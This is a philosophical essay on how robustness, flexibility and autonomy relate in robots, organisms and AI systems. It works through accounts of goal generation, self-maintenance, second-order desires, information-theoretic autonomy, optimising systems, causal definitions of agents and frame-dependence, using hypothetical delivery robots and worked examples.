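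The definition is too easy to satisfy. In Luck and colleagues' framework, an agent generates a goal by retrieving one from a store of known goals, choosing whichever contributes most to its motivations. B's designer could write the store, the motivations and the starting strengths in an afternoon. B would then be fully autonomous under this definition, since Luck and colleagues treat the ability to generate goals as something an agent either has or lacks. It would not be strongly autonomous in Yamada's sense, because it could not revise the number 0.6 or evaluate whether helpfulness was worth having.

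Luck and colleagues accept that designers can steer an autonomous agent by choosing its motivations. But they doubt that people should always want such agents, and warn that goal generation could be very dangerous in a system that controls tanks or missiles. The company that owns B may have a milder form of the same concern, because it wants a robot that needs no help but doesn't develop other interests.

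### Systems that maintain themselves

B's hunger differs from an animal's because an animal that runs out of food dies, while B, if its battery runs flat, stands in the corridor until someone charges it and then works as before. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009) bases its definition on this kind of difference. It requires an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, to be an active source of what happens between it and those surroundings, and to regulate that activity by its own norms.

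Their examples show how a system can fail each requirement. Gas in a container has no identity of its own, because only the container holds it together. A kitten has a norm, because its body temperature has to stay within a certain range, but when its mother warms it, she is the one regulating that temperature. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but the tremors do not follow any norm of hers. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three requirements.

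To be a source of activity, an agent need not supply most of the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements. Barandiaran and colleagues express this with three equations:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since each state affects how the other changes. F and G also depend on a set of background conditions, and p stands for those that the agent can alter. In the third equation, the agent's own state changes p for some stretch of time. The physics of the fall is nearly the same for someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing on rock to falling freely. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable,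 which weakens the equations as a test.

They derive the norms from the way a living thing maintains itself. A bacterium is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible. Any of them would run down in isolation. The network lasts only under certain conditions, so some outcomes are good or bad for the bacterium regardless of any observer. It can fail to find food, in a way that a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. An agent, on the full definition, is a self-sustaining network of this kind that adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help to maintain it.

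B does not qualify, even with its hunger, because its wheels and processor do not keep each other in existence and the only norms it meets are those its designer wrote. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it satisfies only norms imposed from outside. However, they do not restrict agency to living things. Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that none of the three conditions refers to being alive. A set of habits might sustain itself much as a metabolism does, and Barandiaran and colleagues see this as an opportunity for robotics.

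Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) argue in *Autonomy* that this view only appears to contradict that of engineers who call robots autonomous. They distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns what a system does, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it produces and maintains itself. Researchers who have behaviour in mind tend to play down the differences between robots and organisms, while those who have constitution in mind treat the differences as absolute. Both camps could agree that B can have a good deal of behavioural autonomy and no constitutive autonomy, but they could still disagree about whether a goal has to serve an agent's survival to be its own.

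A hunger striker is a hard case for the view that an agent governs itself by maintaining itself. She acts against the needs of her body, yet she seems a better example of self-government than a bacterium. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that she might be maintaining her convictions, because they allow an agent to maintain things other than its metabolism, including its habits and the coherence of its behaviour. But a smoker's habit also maintains itself, since each cigarette helps to sustain the craving. If the smoker wishes she could stop, several of her self-sustaining patterns conflict, and the definition does not determine which of them counts as self-government.

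### Endorsing one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people can have desires about their desires. A reluctant smoker wants a cigarette, which is a first-order desire, but also wants not to want it, which is a second-order desire. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) summarises the account as saying that an autonomous agent must be able to form second-order desires and act on them. The reluctant smoker is not governing herself when she lights up, while a contented smoker may be. A bacterium has no desires about its desires, so it cannot govern itself in this sense.

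The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) distinguishes autonomy as the capacity for self-governance from autonomy as the condition of an agent who exercises that capacity effectively. The reluctant smoker has the capacity, and may exercise it in everything she does except smoking.

One difficulty is explaining why the second-order desire should have final authority, since it is also a desire and also has a cause. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one will need backing too. Another difficulty is that people can endorse values that others have pressed on them. A woman raised to believe that she deserves less than her brothers may think it over carefully and agree. Some philosophers therefore add conditions to the procedure of reflection, about content or about circumstances such as freedom from oppression. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*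 argues for also requiring the ability to respond to reasons.

*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* rejects the view that autonomy requires reflection. It argues that counterexamples refute undemanding versions of this requirement, and that demanding versions exclude people we ordinarily consider autonomous. It proposes that an agent is autonomous when her actions come from her substantive commitments. A father who gets up at night for a sick child could then be acting autonomously even if he has never examined his reasons.

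The four accounts give different results for the same agents:

| | Relies on its own learning | Generates goals from motivations | Maintains itself | Endorses its motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | no | no | no | no |
| AlphaZero | yes | no | no | no |
| Robot B with hunger | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | hardly | only if its need for food is a motivation | yes | no |
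| Reluctant smoker | yes | yes | yes | not when she smokes |

These are not successive levels, because AlphaZero learns far more than a bacterium does but, unlike the bacterium, has nothing at stake.

### Measuring autonomy in bits

None of the four accounts includes a quantitative measure of autonomy. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost, 2008) proposes one and remarks that such measures are surprisingly rare. The measure comes from information theory, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a result that one can already work out has none.

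The measure asks how much the system's present state tells an observer about its next state, once the observer knows what the environment has been doing. In symbols:

A = H(next state | environment) − H(next state | environment, present state)

H is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows whatever follows the bar. If the environment fully determines what the system does next, knowing the present state removes no further uncertainty, so A is zero.

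Four invented systems, each with a one-bit state, show how this works. The environment is also one bit, which a fair coin flip sets at each step. The observer knows the current environment bit but not the system's starting state, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One of the systems uses exclusive-or, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| How the system gets its next state | Uncertainty, knowing the environment | Uncertainty, knowing the present state too | A |
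|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the environment bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a fair coin of its own | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Combines its state and the environment bit by exclusive-or | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blinks, changing from 0 to 1 and back | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The copying system scores zero because the environment determines its next state. The coin-flipping system also scores zero because its next state depends on neither the environment nor its own past. This counts against Sanchis, who required an autonomous agent to make some of its choices at random. The exclusive-or system scores the full bit because predicting its next state requires knowing both the environment and the system itself.

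But the blinking light also scores the full bit. It has no goals, does not respond to its surroundings and repeats the same behaviour for ever, so a high score cannot be sufficient for autonomy. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a short account of the research, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. This helps to explain the light's score, because the light has to store one bit to record whether it is on.

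The scores also depend on what the observer knows. Bertschinger and his co-workers take into account the environment's whole history, not just its current state. An observer who knew that history and each system's starting state could work out every later state of the exclusive-or system and the blinking light, so both would score zero even though neither system had changed.

A more serious problem arises when the system acts on its environment, as any agent does. Suppose a robot with no memory writes its next destination on a whiteboard and then reads it. An observer who knows what the board says can predict the robot's next move without looking at the robot, so the robot scores zero, even though it wrote the instruction itself. The difficulty disappears if the whiteboard counts as part of the robot. In a working paper on the same proposal, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues say that their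 measure works well when a system cannot influence its environment. When the system fully controls its environment, they recommend ignoring the environment's history and measuring only how well the system's present state predicts its next one. Real agents fall between these cases, and measuring their autonomy first requires deciding which effects are due to the system and which to the environment. Ay and colleagues admit that this casts doubt on their original line between the two.

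George's obedient agent would score about zero, because its next action copies what George has said. Franklin and Graesser still count it as autonomous, so on their view a high score is not necessary for autonomy either. The measure captures something closer to independence than to self-government, because it detects whether a system's own state affects what the system does next, but not whether that state has anything to do with a goal.

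### Whether present AI systems govern themselves

Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have genuine autonomy. They start with a low level of autonomy, which they call basic machine autonomy. This is the ability to follow a complex algorithm without human input at the time, which a self-driving car has, unlike a remote-controlled car. Full autonomous agency, which some mature humans have, requires three more things.

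An autonomous agent must be able to generate, modify and rank its own goals. It also needs an adequate range of worthwhile options to have a genuine choice. Formosa and colleagues illustrate this with Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can decide only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. The agent must also be able to reflect critically on its values and change them. They argue that current systems weigh options against criteria that people supplied. A language model may write that it respects itself, but it lacks the self-understanding that self-respect requires.

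They compare such systems to people who have grown up under strong oppression. Training, data and feedback impose "values" on the system, often including human biases, and the system cannot revise them critically.

Dung describes AI systems by their position on five dimensions of agency, rather than asking whether they have genuine agency as a whole. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's mediation), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A system can be high on one and low on another. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting by itself. Animals and programs that play video games continuously do this, but ChatGPT waits for a prompt. To be highly autonomous, a system must also learn in the way described earlier.

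Part of the disagreement is about which concept critical reflection belongs to. Formosa and colleagues make it a condition of full autonomy, while Dung places the ability to reflect on one's reasons under intentionality. If a system learned and acted by itself but never questioned its values, Dung would call it highly autonomous and Formosa and colleagues would say it lacked full autonomy, even if they agreed on every fact about it. Formosa and colleagues also treat autonomy as a spectrum, so the dispute is not about whether autonomy comes in degrees.

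Dung disagrees with Formosa and colleagues about whether chess programs and language models have goals. He holds that they do, based on a predictive test he takes from Daniel Dennett. Formosa and colleagues consider the goal-directedness of such systems more apparent than real, because designers fixed what the systems optimise.

Some of the evidence depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Dung's remark about ChatGPT is right about a model that does nothing until it receives text. But if the harness contains a timer that prompts the model every morning, the model and harness together start acting without a person prompting them. This is an easy way to gain minimal autonomy, which even a blinking light has. Similarly, Formosa and colleagues say that language models cannot learn from experience as they go. A harness that saves notes from one task and supplies them in the next lets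 the whole agent do so to some extent, although learning where files are kept is far from revising one's values.

Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people set most of the goals of AI agents. A passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and an engineer tells a coding agent what to build. The agent is free to choose its sub-goals and plans, which fits Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent made most of the planning decisions. But Chai and Railton do not think this follows from the nature of agency, since people and other animals change their final goals as well as their plans.

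### Goals with outside causes

People who deny that AI is autonomous often argue that a system's goals come from its designers and their training methods, and that a goal someone else gives an agent is not the agent's own. On this view, the system does not govern itself, however capable it becomes.

The obvious reply is that human goals also have outside causes. Nobody chooses the genes that make food attractive, or the parents and schools that influence which careers they can imagine. If having an outside cause meant that a goal was not an agent's own, humans would have no goals of their own either, and the argument would not distinguish machines from humans.

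Someone who wants to keep the argument has to say which outside causes disqualify a goal. Ruling out deliberate design would exclude goals set by a company but not those produced by evolution, which has no intentions. It would also exclude goals that parents deliberately form in their children. Yet a daughter whose parents made sure she would love music can grow up to love it as much as anyone, and her love of music is still her own.

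Manipulation is a better candidate, and it is the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition. Roughly, education leaves a person better able to judge what she has been taught, while manipulation bypasses her judgement. Training a language model is hard to classify this way, because it gives the model the material to state objections to almost any value but also rewards some answers over others whether or not the model could defend them.

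Formosa and colleagues' comparison with oppression combines two claims, that others imposed the system's values and that the system cannot critically revise them. The inability to revise matters more. A system with this inability would lack full autonomy even if its values had arisen by accident. If a system could examine the values it had received, reject some and act differently as a result, it would be odd to count their origin against its autonomy. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose requirements are otherwise strict, take a similar view of social norms, which may originate outside the individual as long as the individual internalises them and stands to succeed or fail by them.

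The appeal to human causes defeats the simple argument, but it does not show that any present system governs itself. To show that, an experimenter would have to find that a system's assessment of a goal changes what it does. The system's written comments on the goal are weak evidence, because a language model can fluently criticise its instructions and then follow them. Even a change in behaviour could come from training that rewarded such changes, although a child's independence can also come from parents who praised her for thinking for herself.

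Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), discusses a related view, that machine agency is parasitic on human agency because machines act on behalf of people. He replies that even if this is so, machines can still act, and one still has to explain what their agency consists in. Similarly, where an agent's goal came from does not settle what the agent can now do with it.

Wherever their motivations came from, a robot and a grown child differ in who can change them. The child's parents cannot directly change what she wants, whereas B's owner can replace the number 0.6 overnight, and could do so again if B revised it. Even if B examined and endorsed its own motivations, it would keep them only as long as the company allowed, so in that respect it would not be independent of the company.

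## How the three properties meet in goal-directed behaviour

An animal looking for food recovers from disturbances, changes its route when it has to and moves without anyone directing it, so it shows some robustness, flexibility and autonomy. In the mid-twentieth century, philosophers and biologists tried to explain behaviour like this with a single concept, goal-directedness, which they came to analyse into two features. Persistence is the tendency to return to a path towards a goal after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find such a path from many starting points. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a homing torpedo. If the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the target ship once they have gone, and it finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west.

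Explaining behaviour by its goal is difficult because the goal lies in the future, and a future state cannot cause present behaviour. For people, the usual answer is that a present intention causes the behaviour. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, says the philosopher Ernest Nagel rejected this as a general account because a tadpole develops into a frog without intending to. Nagel and others wanted an analysis that would cover tadpoles, torpedoes and people.

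### From feedback to fields

Lee and McShea trace two approaches to goal-directed behaviour. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed a mechanism, negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and Richard Braithwaite (1953) looked at the behaviour itself. Sommerhoff held that a goal-directed system must modify its behaviour in relation to its target, and Braithwaite that it must move towards the goal under a variety of circumstances.

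Nagel combined the two approaches in the 1970s. He required both persistence and plasticity, and attributed them to how a system's parts are organised. When a disturbance changes some parts, others compensate. One of his examples was the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%.

In 2012, the biologist Daniel McShea stopped looking for a definition and asked what structure goal-directed systems share. He argued that they all move within a larger "field" that directs them. For a bacterium, the field is the varying concentration of food around it, and for a person groping for a light switch in the dark, it is the surface of the wall. An entity that strays is still inside the field, which guides it back. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) explains that this theory does not require intentionality. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023), Babcock and McShea add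 that their account of goals is compatible with physical determinism.

Field theory complicates the connection between goal-directed behaviour and autonomy, because under this theory much of what directs an entity lies outside it. A bacterium that follows a chemical trail depends on the trail, much as robot B would depend on cameras that supplied the positions of obstacles. The bacterium can still be independent of other agents.

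### How well the two pairs of concepts match

Persistence is a form of active robustness in which the function is to make progress towards the goal. It is active because the system leaves its path and then corrects itself. Tyres that grip a wet floor also make B robust, but they keep it on its path, so it has nothing to correct.

Robustness and persistence also have different uses. A claim about robustness starts from a function that somebody has specified, whereas an experimenter can use persistence to discover a system's goal by disturbing the system and seeing which state it returns to. Okasha discusses an example from Larry Wright, who wrote in 1973 that freshwater plankton change their depth during the day to keep the light around them constant. An experimenter can show this with lamps. Wright thought the plankton benefited from a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks the benefit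 is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. Either way, the plankton would presumably follow the lamps even in a tank where doing so brought no benefit, so persistence shows what a system pursues, which may differ from the benefit of pursuing it.

Plasticity is a weaker match for flexibility. It keeps the goal fixed, so it leaves out switching to another task. A system can also reach one goal from many places with a single unchanging response, as a torpedo does when it always steers towards the loudest engine. Nagel's version of plasticity is more demanding because it also requires different pathways to the goal. In its usual building, robot A may reach the mail room from any desk, but it does badly when somebody blocks a corridor, so it is much less plastic with respect to routes than starting points. Even plasticity of routes is only routing flexibility, which Mayer and colleagues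 class with robustness.

Persistence and plasticity also overlap. A disturbance moves the system to a new position, and recovering means finding the goal from there. Lee and McShea accept that persistence can be understood as a tendency to move towards the goal from any point, but they measure the two features differently. They measure persistence by how much more likely an entity is to move towards the goal than it would be by chance, and plasticity by how much a longer starting distance lengthens the journey, compared with going straight there.

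Suppose a robot in a long corridor moves one metre at a time and heads towards its target desk in 80% of its moves, compared with 50% by chance. It gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 metres per move on average, so it needs about 50 moves from 30 metres away and 100 moves from 60 metres away. Each extra metre of distance adds about 1.67 metres of travel, compared with one metre for a perfect robot. In this simple case, persistence determines plasticity. It may not do so if the robot's accuracy varies, for example if the robot heads reliably for the desk only once it can see it. Lee and McShea applied their measures to bacteria following a chemical trail and a person following a source of heat, and concluded that persistence and plasticity are partly independent.

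### The ball in the bowl

A ball dropped into a bowl settles at the bottom from any starting point and returns there if pushed aside. It shows both plasticity and persistence, yet hardly anyone would call it an agent or say it has a goal.

Nagel replied by following Sommerhoff in requiring independent mechanisms, a condition called "orthogonality" that is meant to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure, but the idea seems to be that the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary separately. If somebody cuts the wire between a thermostat and its heater, the room can get cold without the heating coming on. But in a given bowl, the ball's position fixes the force that pulls it back, so nobody can displace the ball without also producing the correction. Turning the bowl upside down, however, removes the correction in roughly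 the way that cutting the wire does. Whether the ball meets the condition therefore depends on whether we treat the bowl as part of the system or as a fixed background.

The biologist Ernst Mayr did not count the ball's behaviour as goal-directed because it is governed only by natural laws, not by an internal program. Nagel objected that this criterion would also exclude a clock, which Mayr wanted to include, and that it would include the knee reflex, which follows a program but has no goal.

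Another reply is to require that the system itself control the behaviour, which brings autonomy into the definition. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, require a system to initiate an action in relation to a goal, to compensate for disturbances or try other strategies, and to end the action in a meaningful way, for instance by registering success or giving up. The ball meets none of these conditions. Whoever lets go of it starts the movement, it has no other strategy, and it stops wherever friction and the shape of the bowl stop it, even in a dent halfway down. The drawback of this reply is that the torpedo may fail too, since the crew starts its journey.

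Some researchers treat agency as a matter of degree instead of looking for a line between agents and non-agents. Longin (2020) argues in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* that strict definitions of agency exclude every AI system and loose ones include them all, so neither can distinguish a humanoid robot from diagnostic software. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* rates systems on eight dimensions, including goal-directedness, flexibility and autonomy. By Crook's rough estimates, a video recommendation program is high on goal-directedness and moderate to high on flexibility, but low to moderate on autonomy because it acts only when a user prompts it.

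Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree does not by itself solve the problem of the ball. A marble in a bowl of honey would move almost straight to the bottom from anywhere on the side, so it would score better on both of Lee and McShea's measures than a bacterium, which wanders. Lee and McShea say that their measures are meant for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and cannot be used to identify them. A scale of goal-directedness would help with the ball only if it measured something that the ball has little of.

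### Goals that do not exist

The ball shows that the analysis includes too much, but it also seems to leave out searches for things that don't exist. Israel Scheffler raised this problem in 1959, and philosophers call it the problem of the missing goal object. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone. If neither exists, neither can send signals to correct a searcher's path, so negative feedback from the goal cannot explain the search. In 1984 Douglas Ehring raised a related problem for Nagel, who required a system to be capable of adjusting itself to reach its goal. No system can do this if its goal is impossible.

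Suppose someone in the mail room tells B to take a parcel to room 417, which does not exist. B searches the fourth floor, goes round a trolley, and resumes the search after somebody carries B back to the lift. This looks goal-directed, but no path to the room exists, so B cannot be returning to one.

The natural explanation is that B has a representation of the goal, such as the number 417 in its memory, and compares each door with it. The feedback then comes from doors that exist. This answers Scheffler but requires internal representations, which Nagel wanted to avoid because he doubted that anything in a tadpole resembles a desire or a belief. Barandiaran and Rama's conditions also help, because under them giving up coherently is a proper ending. If B checks every door on the floor and then returns the parcel, its behaviour makes sense as a search. There would be less reason to think a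 robot was searching if it wandered for the same length of time until its battery ran flat.

Independent mechanisms and degrees do not help much with this example. Separate parts can correct each other only if something specifies a target, and progress towards room 417 cannot be scored because there is no location from which to measure distance.

### Target sets and basins

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) returns to the older, behavioural approach, but applies it to whole physical systems instead of agents. An optimising system tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so despite perturbations. In the terms of the earlier debate, the width of the basin corresponds to plasticity and recovery from perturbations corresponds to persistence.

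Flint's simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it according to this rule:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and after many steps the number settles near 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the number still moves back to 1.414. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash after this kind of interference.

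The basin is smaller than the essay assumes, since it doesn't include every number that the computer can represent. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess of 100 jumps to about −3,900, then moves further away at every step. The range of perturbations therefore has to be specified even for one line of arithmetic.

Under this definition, a team of builders with their materials is an optimising system, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite is not one, because if pushed, it stays in a new orbit. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle is not one either, because water that gets out does not return. Like persistence, the definition therefore excludes passive robustness.

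Flint counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimising system. It recovers from changes in position and speed, but not from a barrier across the slope. Flint calls the system more robust if it also includes a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The ball example requires this kind of scale, which ranks systems by the variety of perturbations they recover from and by how directly they reach the target. The ranking isn't always clear, however, because Flint points out that reversing one calculation in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point, a failure that can't happen with the ball alone.

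That failure also illustrates retargetability, which a system has if a tiny physical change can give it a new target while leaving it an optimising system. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot deliver its parcel to another desk, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to another part of the valley. Retargetability therefore separates the ball from the robot more sharply than robustness does. It is a kind of flexibility about goals, but anyone who can make the change can use it, and the robot need not have any say in its own goals.

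Flint deliberately avoids asking which part of a system does the optimising. The answer is fairly clear for a system made up of a robot and a vase, but no part of a tree grows the rest. A person may need a liver to earn money, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver optimises the bank balance. This makes the account less useful for questions about autonomy, because we have to separate an agent from its surroundings before we can ask whether it is independent of them.

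### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Flint leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the flow as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

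Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the chosen side with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice gets worse and p falls to 0.25, the two chances swap. A mouse that has learned about the change should then choose left in order to slip right. Moving the cheese to the left while keeping p at 0.75 would also make left the better choice. If the mouse's policy changes in response, the mouse counts as an agent.

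An experimenter can also test what the mouse is pursuing by making the cheese equally likely whichever side the mouse ends up on. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. This test changes how an animal's actions lead to results, unlike outcome devaluation, which changes how much the animal values a result. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a similar definition of agency but also requires the system to represent how its actions relate to their outcomes.

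Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy available, which no delivery robot does. Another is that separate agents never share a goal. When a person and a robot work towards the same result, the procedure attributes all the decisions to a single agent, so it cannot show how independent the robot is of the person, which is often what we want to know about its autonomy.

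### The ball, the thermostat and robot B

A ball in a bowl is an optimising system in Flint's sense. It isn't an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, because it would still roll downhill if someone reshaped the bowl so that rolling downhill led into a side pocket.

A thermostat, its heater and the room also form an optimising system. If the room has cooled to 14 degrees and somebody shuts the door, the temperature returns to 20. A slight turn of the dial gives the system a new target. Kenton and colleagues imagine a heater that cools the room instead of warming it. The thermostat would keep switching it on because the room was too cold, making the room even colder. The thermostat is not an agent because it does not adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and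 colleagues apply the same reasoning to programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the program it produces generally isn't, because the program's policy no longer changes. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Robot B, the building and a parcel form an optimising system whose target is the parcel on the right desk, though B misses that target with one parcel in five even on ordinary days. Changing the address retargets the system. It is harder to establish whether B meets Kenton and colleagues' criterion. When B goes round a blocked corridor, it may be following a fixed rule, which can respond to new information without changing. The new building is a better test because the same turn leads somewhere else there. B explores, changes its routes and delivers more parcels, which looks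 like a change of policy. Robot A adapts to the new building only if its engineers are counted as part of the system, as with the thermostat and its designers.

| | Optimising system (Flint) | Small change that gives a new target | Agent (Kenton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | yes, weakly | none | no |
| Thermostat | yes, with the heater and the room | turning the dial | only together with its designers |
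| Robot B | yes, with the building and the parcel | changing the address | yes, if new routes count as a new policy |

B's last entry is conditional because whether B has adapted depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is the set of routes B takes, exploration changes it, so B has adapted. If the policy is B's whole program, including the part that makes maps, it stays the same throughout and B has not adapted.

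### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every judgement about agency involves choices of this kind. The paper starts by dividing Barandiaran and colleagues' definition into four conditions. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that applying each condition requires a prior, arbitrary choice. Together, the four choices form a reference frame.

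They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick that can count as part of either the person or the surroundings. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who acknowledge that their results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller of the icy squares left out the cheese, the procedure would identify the mouse's goal as its position. They argue, as above, that adaptation also depends on the description, since one can describe a policy as responding to its inputs or as a fixed function.

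Any behaviour is consistent with some goal, so a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. If the reward is always zero, every action is equally good, so zero reward is consistent with anything a system does. Some further principle is needed to exclude such trivial goals. The formal measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also depends explicitly on more than behaviour, since it is defined relative to a given utility function, a class of utility functions or a set of variables. Okasha raises a related doubt about an assumption that Mayr and Nagel shared in the older debate, that goal-directedness is an objective property and not something people project onto nature.

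An opponent can accept that judgements of agency require a frame but deny that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Describing a rock as trying to roll downhill adds nothing to what can be predicted from physics, whereas knowing that B is taking a parcel to a certain desk helps to predict which way it will turn at an obstacle. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames but don't defend any principle. They could reply that what is useful depends on who is predicting, since someone who could calculate every movement of B's motors would not need to mention its goal.

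The argument also does not show that the overall judgement changes with the frame for every system. Abel and colleagues claim that the result changes for many or nearly all systems, depending on the condition, and for the source of action they claim only that such cases exist. A healthy adult might count as an agent in every reasonable frame and a rock in none. To rule this out, Abel and colleagues would have to argue that the choice of which frames are reasonable is also arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

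A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be real. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Similarly, it can be true both that a thermostat alone does not adapt to a reversed heater and that the thermostat together with its designers does. People who disagree about the thermostat may be describing different systems. The comparison is incomplete, though, because physicists have a rule for converting speed from one frame to another, and nobody has given such a rule for agency.

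Some opponents would reject the first step, in which an observer chooses the boundary. Longin presents an argument that an outside observer cannot determine an agent's boundary, because the observer is also an individual and would need another observer to determine its boundary, and so on without end. On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, an organism avoids this regress by maintaining its own boundary. Longin thinks that AI systems can also have boundaries that don't depend on an outside observer, because a system's program has to distinguish the system from its surroundings for the two to interact. But B's designer wrote its program and could have written it to treat the charging point as part of the robot.

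## How the three properties support, limit and come apart from one another

In general, none of the three properties implies another. A thermostat is robust to changes in the weather but inflexible, because it has only two actions and cannot learn a third. A clockwork toy is autonomous in the sense that nobody steers or helps it until the spring runs down, but it has little flexibility or robustness, because it makes the same movement wherever it is and a table leg can stop it.

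A remotely operated robot can be robust and flexible without being autonomous. Suppose an operator sends one into a collapsed building and controls it by radio. It keeps working in dust and heat, and it can climb stairs, open doors and carry loads, but it does nothing until the operator tells it to. This robot is flexible in the sense that it has a range of responses, but the operator switches between them. If flexibility means switching between responses, the robot would have to do some of the switching itself, for example by changing from wheels to legs on rough ground while the operator still chose every destination. It would then be flexible in how it moves but still depend on the operator for where it goes. An agent that is flexible in this second sense therefore always has a little autonomy, but only over the responses it switches between itself.

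Flexibility doesn't guarantee robustness either. Imagine a robot C that learns a new building in ten minutes, compared with B's two hours, but stores its map so that moving one chair makes the whole map useless. C is very flexible, but a small disturbance destroys what it has learned. Neural networks can have a related weakness called catastrophic forgetting, in which the learning itself is the disturbance, because training on a new task overwrites what the network learned for an old one.

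In practice, flexibility and independence both need a minimum of robustness somewhere in the system, although these cases show that neither logically implies it. A toy that broke at the first touch would not act independently for long, and C could not learn anything if moving a chair also damaged the software that makes its maps.

### Three proposed orderings

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) puts robustness and flexibility on a single scale of generalisation, the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those met before. Systems at the bottom of the scale, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation, do not generalise because nothing about their task is uncertain. Local generalisation, which Chollet equates with robustness, means handling new examples of a known kind, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks.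 An image classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs does this when it labels a new photograph correctly.

Broad generalisation, or flexibility, means handling a broad category of tasks and environments "without further human intervention", including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. One of Chollet's examples is a domestic robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The highest level, extreme generalisation, extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet's examples are humans and possibly other intelligent species.

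The scale helps explain why robot A can deliver 90% of parcels on wet floors but only 10% in a new building. Wet floors are a variation on conditions that A's engineers prepared it for, and the new building is not. Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to both the system and its developer. If B's designers had secretly given it a plan of the new building, its 60% delivery rate on arrival would show less generalisation than it seems to, even though B had never been there.

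However, a single scale implies that a system with broad generalisation also has the local kind, and robot C has only the broad kind. The scale also leaves out some robust systems. Chollet says that a sorting program proven correct does not count as generalising to all lists of numbers, yet it keeps its function whatever order the numbers come in. In ordinary terms, B's detour around the blocked corridor is both robust and flexible, but on this scale its classification depends on what B's designers expected. If they expected blocked corridors and trained B on them, the detour is local generalisation and therefore robustness. If nobody expected them, it may count as flexibility.

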